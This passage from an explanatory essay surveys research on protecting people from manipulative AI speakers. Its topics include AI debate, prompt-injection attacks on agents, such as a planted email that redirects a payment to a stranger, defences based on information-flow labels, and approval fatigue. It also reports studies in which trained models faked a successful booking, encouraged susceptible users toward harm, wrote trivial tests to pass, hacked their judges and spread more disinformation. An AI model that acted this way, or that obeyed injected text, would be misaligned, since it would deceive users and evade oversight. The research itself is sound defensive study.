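The prosecutor who designed his own investigation left 60 defendants facing conviction, 30 of them innocent. The judge thought each of the 60 was 50% likely to be guilty. Suppose the defence lawyer may now order another test on the defendants. If only the decisive test is available, he orders it, because his clients face conviction anyway, and the 30 innocent people go free.

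If the defence lawyer can design the test, he will prefer one that exposes a single guilty client and reveals nothing about the others. The judge then thinks that 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty, which is just under half, so she acquits them all. But the prosecutor can respond with another test. As long as the judge is unsure about a defendant, whichever side is about to lose that case gains by ordering one more test, so an exchange without a time limit ends only when she is certain. If the exchange stops early, the result may depend on which side ordered the last test.

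Tarsney proposes a standing opponent of this kind. His "defensive systems" are AI systems trained to detect misleading statements by other AI systems and to attach an assessment and the missing context. When the dealer's assistant mentions cheap insurance, the defensive system might add the price of a typical repair. Developers could train it by rewarding replies that move people towards the beliefs they reach after a long inquiry. This would be expensive, but developers would have to do it only once for each generation of AI, not for every model on the market.

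Governments could require such notes on all AI-generated content and pay for them with a tax on the companies that run the models. Companies could also adopt them as an industry standard, or charities could offer them as a browser plug-in. Tarsney would support compulsory notes only with very strong assurance that the training was politically neutral, for instance because the human feedback came from a random sample of the population. He also wants AI-generated content to show exactly which model produced it, the prompt and the unedited output. If the prompt had been visible, participants in the persuasion experiments would have seen that the model was instructed to argue for one side.

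He expects a defensive system to withstand somewhat stronger opponents, because it is easier to lead people towards the beliefs they would reach with full information and time than away from them. A deceiver has to keep people from finding evidence that the defender can show them, and it has to keep its lies consistent with one another, whereas true statements already are. He adds that even very intelligent humans don't have unlimited powers of persuasion, since Einstein couldn't talk the world out of nuclear weapons.

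Since Tarsney wrote, AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters on policy questions, and listeners in those experiments barely noticed which speakers were inaccurate. Inconsistent lies may therefore damage a speaker's credibility less than he assumed. However, nobody in the experiments was there to point out the errors, and his argument is about situations where somebody does point them out.

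Working out in advance which systems are inclined to mislead is a different task from defending people from one statement, and Tarsney sees no natural advantage for the defender in it. He suggests that developers create artificial advantages. They could let the defensive system inspect the other system fully while hiding its own existence. They could also let it stage thousands of false scenarios, such as a conversation with a gullible military officer, and wipe the other system's memory after each.

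None of this settles why Nora should believe the notes. If she trusts the defensive system because it has been right about small things for a year, she trusts it for the same reason she trusted the dealer's assistant. The difference has to come from how its makers trained it and who can alter it, neither of which she can see.

### Human judges of AI debates

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed a related method, AI debate, in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two similar systems argue for opposing answers to a set question, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues conjectured that lying to a human judge is harder than refuting the lie, and that systems trained to win would therefore learn to argue for the truth. But the judge is also a listener whose beliefs both systems are trying to change.

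*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) surveys the first experiments and reports mixed results. Short debates about a text didn't make judges more accurate. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Without a hidden text, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

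Two later studies chose their judges by what they already believed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources and answering the judge's questions. In the others a single copy argued for one side, which was the right one about half the time. These are the percentages of correct judgements before and after:

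| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate ended 10 points ahead overall, though its lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. More alarmingly, in 140 of the single-adviser sessions the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and in half of these the judge gave up the right answer. Debate reduced this danger. Depending on how confident they had been, between 12% and 20% of judges who started out right were wrong after a debate, compared with 27% to 41% after a session with a single adviser.

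Carro and colleagues used ten little-known scientific and technical topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than chance, while a session with a single adviser barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, so the comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of debate.

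Combining the votes of several people who had read a debate, with more weight given to the confident ones, helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing. The researchers also had the two debaters write at the same time, because earlier work had suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second.

A reply from the other side seems to protect human judges somewhat, most clearly against being talked out of correct answers they already had, as can happen with a lone speaker. But all these questions had known answers, and the debaters were copies of one model, so if both had the same reason to leave something out, the judge would never hear about it.

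### AI systems as judges

An AI system could also be the outside party that judges on Nora's behalf. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated particular people and their views on COVID-19 were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Results were less encouraging in Carro and colleagues' study, where reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. None of three small open models improved significantly, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

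AI judges on a panel also swayed one another. The researchers planted true beliefs in some judges and false ones in others, then let the judges discuss each debate. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in only 8.6%. With a mixture of models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. So if Nora relies on a panel, it should probably combine different systems.

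The hardest case is a speaker trained against its judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which developers trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call "judge hacking". A human listener is in the judge's position if a company trains its assistant on the reactions of people like her.

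### What the speaker knows about the listener

Robustness concerns the speaker's influence on the decision to accept, while transparent endorsement concerns what the speaker knows. A password checker can safely accept a stranger's guess because the stranger chose it without knowing the password.

Something similar may hold for arguments. When Nora finds an argument convincing, she takes that as a sign that it is good. Suppose that, among arguments written for the general public, 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones convince her, and that she meets equally many of each. Then a convincing argument is good with probability

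$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2} = 0.75$$

Now suppose the speaker knows that she never questions anyone who mentions a sick parent, and that she is ashamed of having failed physics. It can fit its bad arguments to her, and 50% of them convince her. When she feels convinced, the probability that the argument is good is now $0.6/1.1$, or about 55%. Her reaction is weaker evidence because the speaker wrote the message knowing what would convince her.

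This is only an analogy, and the formal rule doesn't carry over. Transparent endorsement blocks data that its author couldn't read, so it wouldn't stop a speaker who knows Nora's weak points, just as the repaired checker doesn't stop a thief who has learned the password. Taken literally, the rule would also do harm, because it forbids a secret to determine whether a program endorses a stranger's input. Nora believed the remark about worn tyres partly because she remembered her brother's car, a private fact that the assistant didn't know. A rule that stopped such memories from affecting what she accepts would prevent her from using what she knows to judge what she hears.

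Good advice often depends on private knowledge, too. A doctor who didn't know Nora's history would advise her badly, and a teacher who knows that she failed physics can start from the right place. For AI agents that nobody fully trusts, Tarsney suggests withholding as much as possible about the personalities, jobs, abilities and locations of the people they talk to, so that they can't easily pick the best moment to deceive. That restriction suits an untrusted system better than a family doctor, who needs to know about the patient.

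### Experiments with personal data

How much this matters depends on how much a speaker gains from knowing its listener. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans took part in ten-minute written debates on 30 topics, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another participant or against GPT-4. In half of the 600 debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 was told to use this information. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

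The researchers estimated the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with debates against a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

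Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the human baseline. The original article also reported that this version significantly beat GPT-4 without the data (P = 0.04), and concluded that personalisation made the difference. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in their *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The advantage of personal data is +48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), so the experiment can't rule out that the data made no difference. They attribute this to the small groups, which is fair, since each kind of opponent had only 150 debates.

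Larger experiments, including the British one with 76,977 people, suggest that personalisation has a small effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a divided wider literature, in which messages fitted to people's personality or values can persuade better than generic ones, but other large studies find that targeting adds little to a strong generic prompt. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly tested personalisation.

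Results for donations are similarly uneven. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in only one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

Most of these experiments gave the speaker a few facts about the listener and one occasion to use them. An assistant that has talked to Nora for a year could know which appeals she has never resisted, which is far more useful than six demographic details. Salvi and colleagues expect psychological traits to have stronger effects than demographic ones, though their own data can't show it. For now, keeping personal data from a speaker would probably protect people less than letting someone else answer the speaker.

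## People as the approving step in AI agents

Some software already uses a person's judgement as formal endorsement. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read its user's emails, browse the web or send money. Many agents stop before an important action and ask the user to confirm it. If she does, the action goes ahead even if untrusted text has influenced it.

AI agents need a person to approve their actions because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of her inbox, where one email says to forward all her files to a stranger. The agent may obey the email. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, Schneier on Security, 2025) classes it as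 a failure of input integrity, along with the faulty sensor data that caused Boeing 737 MAX aircraft to pitch down.

### Labels inside an agent

In 2023 Simon Willison, a programmer, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues added labels to this arrangement in a 2025 system called CaMeL. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call.

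FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses labels closer to Biba's. Each value the agent computes gets the label of its least trusted input. The planning model's context follows the same rule, so after the model reads one web page, everything it does is untrusted, much as under the low-water mark policy. FIDES avoids this by storing an untrusted email in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it.

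The policy then restricts "consequential" actions, such as making a payment. If $\ell_f$ is the label on the decision to call a tool and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels on the details of the call, the strict version of the policy allows it only if

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \text{trusted}$$

where $\sqcup$ picks the less trusted of two labels. A looser version checks only the sensitive details. It might require a trusted recipient for a message, for instance, but let the text come from anywhere.

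Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. For GPT-4o, the table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding cases the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged, and what percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
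|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. Some of that loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES has to prevent. For CaMeL, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that nearly all attacks on AgentDojo failed and that task performance was "comparable". "Comparable" seems generous, since Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from such systems at up to 30%.

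Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, also think the usual comparison is unfair, because an unprotected agent in real use keeps asking its user for permission and the benchmarks don't count these requests. They built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives its planner the policies so it can plan around them, and counted how often each agent needed a person. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

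### A bill from a stranger

Suppose Nora's assistant works like this, and she asks it to pay the bill from her garage. Her inbox contains an emailed bill for £480 from an address almost identical to the garage's, with a note that the garage has changed its bank.

1. Nora's request enters the system with a trusted label.
2. The agent fetches the email. The software labels it untrusted and shows the planner only a variable name.
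3. The planner has the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number. Both values are untrusted because the email is.
4. The planner proposes the payment. The decision to pay is trusted, since it follows from Nora's request, but the account number isn't, so the policy check fails.
5. The software asks Nora whether to pay £480 to this account.
6. Nora has seen the email, so she knows that the garage has a new bank. She confirms, and the money goes to the stranger.

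The design worked as promised. If the system met the full definition of integrity with exceptions, two runs with different emails could lead to different payments only if Nora had approved something in one of them. FIDES guarantees somewhat less. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents and instead prove a secrecy property that covers data the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which has a formal endorsement construct with its own theorem, objects that this secrecy property is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. In Nora's case, the weaker guarantee is still enough to ensure that the email can't cause a payment without her approval.

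The design doesn't verify that the account belongs to the garage. It leaves that to Nora, who believes it because of the email. Fixed rules trigger the question, so the attacker couldn't stop it from appearing, but he could influence her answer. The same weakness exists when a speaker can influence a listener's decision to accept what the speaker says.

The labels don't show this weakness, because FIDES treats messages from the user as trusted by default. Nora's "yes" gets a trusted label whatever she has just been reading. If the software applied the same rule to her as to the planner, her "yes" would be labeled untrusted once she had read the email, and it couldn't release the payment.

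Untrusted text can also reach Nora through the agent's replies. Costa and colleagues treat replies as inconsequential, so they allow untrusted text in them, and they point out that an email could contain instructions to make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A designer could apply the policy to replies too, but the agent could then never tell Nora what a stranger had written to her.

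PRUDENTIA can prompt Nora to approve a single action or to endorse the whole email, which relabels its text as trusted and lets the planner read it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs, where one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This saves Nora time if the email is honest. But if one of the jobs came from the stranger, her endorsement covers that job too, and she won't be asked about it separately.

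The security results depend on how well a person judges the actions she is asked to approve. In the AgentDojo experiments no attack succeeds, partly because the researchers assume that a person would review and stop any harmful action the software refers to her. They state this assumption openly, and it's a reasonable simplification for comparing planners, but it means that nobody measured how well people catch harmful actions.

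### How closely people look

Security researchers have long doubted this assumption. Steven Furnell and Kerry-Lynn Thomson published an article on "security fatigue" in 2009. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises older research on permission prompts and warnings, which found that people often don't understand the request and that they pay less attention to a warning each time they see it.

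The figures for AI agents support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* relays an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. It's more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval.

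Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check that it sells. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't hurt them. They might have been more careful with their own files, but even a refusal rate several times higher than 5% would be low.

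In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share projects, over about seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code also gets more approvals and needs fewer comments, and they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

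Many users stop answering approval requests. According to Resilient Cyber, new Claude Code users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they haven't necessarily stopped watching. Still, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched the requests off, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to answer well.

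### Better questions, and fewer of them

Showing Nora the exact action instead of a summary would help. "Pay the garage?" makes it easy to say yes, whereas "Pay £480 to account 30718842?" gives her something to check. But an exact prompt isn't enough if she can't interpret it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which is exact and looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends explaining what extra access a request would allow and whether a less intrusive way exists.

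Approval requests can also mislead the people who read them. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of requests that resist this to future work, but suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, which the attacker can't alter. Nora would then read that the account number came from an unknown sender's email. This is probably the most useful thing the software could tell her, because it draws her attention to where she got the belief that the garage has changed banks.

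Asking people for approval less often should also help, if attention wears out with use. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes that one approval should cover later tool calls that stay within the same decision. Software can also reduce the number of questions by answering some itself. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) do this in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. In their system, SA-CUA, a component that never sees the untrusted value works out from trusted sources what the value should be, and a fixed rule then compares the two. This resembles checked endorsement but is stricter, because the untrusted value can't affect the standard it has to meet.

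For Nora's bill, the trusted source could be her contact book. If the garage's account number is in it, the stranger's number doesn't match, and the payment stops without Nora being asked. The stranger can make the check fail but can't get his own number accepted. FIDES also allows a weaker protection, which is to limit the form of an answer. It can let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer extracted from an email, on the grounds that one bit is too little for an attack. Seip and colleagues argue that one bit can be enough to send the planner down the wrong branch, and anyone can write an email that makes the answer to "Is a bill overdue?" yes.

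They compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for operating a screen. These percentages are for Qwen3.8-27B. The first two columns come from 65 tasks where an attacker presents instructions as a necessary step, and the last two from tasks without attacks.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded at least once in three runs | Completed under attack | Completed, OSWorld tasks | Completed, UCM-B tasks |
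|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 46.2 | 95.4 | 58.3 | 90.9 |
| CaMeL-CUA | 0 | 18.5 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| SA-CUA | 0 | 86.2 | 30.6 | 50.5 |

SA-CUA did far better than CaMeL-CUA but completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. Some of those tasks depend on information that no independent source can confirm. If Nora asks for a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's page is often the only evidence of whether it does. The agent then has to give up or go back to asking her, so she is left with the questions that are hardest to check.

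Anthropic instead made an AI classifier the default judge for most Claude Code users in August 2026. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had designed to find its weak points. So it is probably better than a tired human at this job, but it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that labels give, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

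When the agent asks for approval may matter as much as how it words the question. CaMeL's planner writes its program from the user's request before anyone opens the email. If Nora reviewed the plan then, the stranger would have had no chance to influence her. The Claude Code figures also suggest that people do think about plans. Nora couldn't approve an account number she hadn't seen yet, but she could set a condition on it, such as paying no more than £500 and only to accounts she has paid before.

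## Restricting what the speaker aims at instead of what the listener hears

All the rules so far apply to a message as it enters Nora's mind, or to her state of mind afterwards. One could instead let her hear anything and restrict how the speaker chooses what to say. The assistant may then tell her about a crash, even if this changes her mind completely, as long as it didn't choose that message in order to change her mind.

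This turns noninterference around. Let $k$ be what the assistant knows about the car, and $b$ its predictions of what Nora would believe after each thing it might say. It picks a message $g(k, b)$, and the rule requires, for every $k$, $b$ and $b'$,

$$g(k, b) = g(k, b')$$

The predictions are now the untrusted input, and the choice of message is the trusted output. Nora's actual beliefs don't appear in the formula, so a warning about her brakes passes no matter how much it alarms her. But an assistant fails if it mentions the crash only to buyers it predicts won't be bothered by it.

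Engineers can rerun a program with different predictions, which nobody can do with Nora's mind. But a neural network doesn't store its predictions in a labelled place where an engineer could swap them. Researchers have therefore mostly studied training, particularly which kinds reward a system for using such predictions.

### Drawing the incentives

Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing with a node for the system's decision, a node for its reward, nodes for everything else that matters, and arrows from causes to effects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used such drawings to work out what a system may have an incentive to observe and what it may have an incentive to control. Suppose a dealer pays Nora's assistant a commission:

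message → Nora's belief about the crash → purchase → commission

The system can have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) formally defines this incentive under the name "instrumental control incentive". Nora's belief lies on the path to the commission, so the assistant may gain by controlling it. Whether it does depends on quantities such as how much her belief affects what she buys.

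Now suppose the dealer drops the commission, and an auditor scores each message against the car's records:

message → auditor's score → reward

message → Nora's belief about the crash → purchase

The message still changes Nora's belief, but her belief no longer affects the assistant's reward. The auditor's good opinion does affect it, so the auditor now needs protection from manipulation.

The arrows must show real causes. Suppose each message always produces the same belief in Nora. A diagram could then show the message causing the purchase directly, with her belief as a side effect that has no influence on the purchase. This diagram gives the same probabilities as the correct one however the assistant behaves, but it shows no incentive to control her belief. *Agent Incentives* has similar pairs of diagrams, so records of what people heard, believed and bought may not be enough to identify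 the correct diagram.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training a system as if one of the arrows were missing. It calls part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is both subtle, meaning designers can't easily write a good reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may disagree about which beliefs are best, and it may be unethical for them to choose. The method therefore removes the reward for influencing those beliefs instead of trying to reward the right ones.

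For Nora, it would work like this:

1. The designers separate the delicate part of the situation, her belief about the crash, from the rest, such as the car's records.
2. They choose a default message, for instance saying nothing about crashes, and estimate what she would believe after it.
3. Whenever the assistant tries a message in training, they calculate its reward as if she held that baseline belief, whatever the message would really do to her.
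4. They train the assistant to maximise this calculated reward.

Ordinary training maximises the expected value of $R(a, Z_a)$, where $a$ is the message and $Z_a$ is the belief that follows from it. The path-specific objective replaces this with $R(a, Z_{\bar a})$, where $\bar a$ is the default message. The default must not depend on the message being scored, or the speaker would again have an incentive to influence the listener's belief.

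Suppose the reward is 10 times Nora's chance of buying the car, plus up to 3 points from the auditor. If the assistant says nothing about crashes, her chance of buying is 0.5.

| Message | Auditor's points | Real chance of buying | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It has never crashed" (false) | 0 | 0.9 | 9 | 5 |
| "It crashed two years ago" (true) | 3 | 0.1 | 4 | 8 |

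Path-specific training favours the truth in a case where ordinary training favours the lie. The sale adds the same 5 points to both path-specific rewards, so it can't affect the choice. Without the auditor, every message would earn 5 points and the assistant would learn nothing, so the designers still have to include a reward that gives it a good reason to speak.

Harms's formula for corrigibility penalised an AI for moving a person's values away from the default case, but here the assistant receives no penalty, whatever Nora ends up believing.

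Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on an agent trying to reach an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a man is blocking it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short way, while an agent trained as if the man always stayed on the path takes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, the second agent takes the short way.

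They count this as an advantage, because the agent still responds to changes it didn't aim to cause. This response is less attractive when the delicate thing is a belief. If the assistant misleads Nora by accident on Monday, then on Tuesday it may treat her mistake as part of the situation and benefit from it, and the method gives it no incentive to correct her.

### Side effects

Removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. The researchers compare this to computer security. Making users type "Delete my_repo" prevents accidental deletions but not malicious ones, while a secret password prevents both. Path-specific objectives suit things that are robust to accidents but not to attacks. The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be like this, since most people encounter influences from many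 directions.

The second experiment involved something less stable, users' preferences. A population of simulated recommender systems showed ten types of article to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. The best systems periodically replaced the worst. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but they didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

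The method also needs more information than designers usually have. When a decision has effects over several steps, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific effect, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to observe at least some of the person's beliefs and decide which ones are delicate. Nora's beliefs about the crash, the price and the seller affect one another, so it would be hard to treat only one as delicate.

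### When the listener also trains the speaker

The incentives change if Nora's feedback determines what the assistant pursues:

message → Nora's beliefs → her feedback → the assistant's goal → reward

Nora's feedback is useful only if she can react to what the assistant does, so designers can't simply delete the arrow into her beliefs. But they can change how the assistant learns from her, and the diagram gives a different result for each method.

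| Arrangement | Incentive to influence her beliefs | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant earns reward whenever she is pleased | To make her easier to please | The incentive itself |
| It pursues its current goal and expects that she may revise it | To stop her from changing her mind | The incentive itself |
| It pursues its current goal and plans as if she will never revise it | None | Its plans fail when she does revise it |
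| It pursues the goal she would have given it after a fixed, harmless conversation | None | Someone must design that conversation and predict her answers |
| Her feedback trains only a new assistant, never the one that talked to her | None for the one that talked to her | She can't correct an assistant partway through |

The incentive to stop her changing her mind is the least obvious. Suppose Nora asks for the cheapest car, but would ask for the safest if she read the crash-test results. An assistant that plans ahead and scores its plans by how cheap the car is does better if she never reads them, because her instructions then stay the same. It has this incentive even though it earns no commission.

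Training a new assistant removes the reward for influencing Nora over time. But the new assistant still learns from her ratings which answers she liked, including any that flattered her.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) rewards each step separately and adds a supervisor's approval based on how useful the step looks for the future, without waiting for the outcome. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it got less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

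An assistant trained this way has no incentive to make Nora more receptive on Monday so that it can sell her something on Friday. It still has an incentive to make its supervisor think well of Monday's message. The researchers point this out, and they also note that their method can't prevent sycophancy, because telling users what they want to hear takes only one step.

### What training on people's reactions produces

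An incentive in a diagram matters only if training produces a system that acts on it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated users whose tastes shifted towards whatever they expected to find more engaging. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a recommender could keep them more engaged. The researchers compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained on long-term engagement. They also scored the recommendations by users' initial tastes and by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations.

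| Recommender | Engagement | By initial tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender moved users' tastes towards one small region. It got the most engagement, but its recommendations had about zero value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalised version unsurprisingly scored high on the last two measures, since its training rewarded them, but it got about 30% less engagement. The researchers built the simulation so that changing tastes would increase engagement, so it shows that such training can have this effect, but not how often it does.

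Something similar happens with language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Unlike the model in the Gemini study, this one had no instructions to manipulate anyone, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

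In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage the users who would reward it for doing so.

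The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the drug-use setting susceptible, meaning they rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

Ordinary tests can easily miss this. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Tests could also miss the problem in the dose program, since it might react only to a phrase nobody had tried.

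Attempts to fix the training helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples made little difference, even when they were 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better and stopped the lies about bookings. But the trained model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the reply, but a search for stated bad intentions would have found very little. All the users were simulated, usually by another small language model, so the behaviour could be much more or less common with real people. The researchers got similar behaviour from Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

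El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model trained on the winner. In a second version it also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message, which is the kind of information that the rule at the start of this section would keep out of the choice. These are the percentages of messages that an AI judge marked as misleading before and after this second kind of training:

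| Type of message | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Campaign messages with disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Most of these rates rose, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The abstract reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama's sales task, which is an increase from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 across the 1,024 products in the test. Qwen's social media result is much more worrying because its disinformation nearly tripled, though Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, so training on simulated customers made Llama somewhat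 better at selling to real ones.

### Whose preferences count

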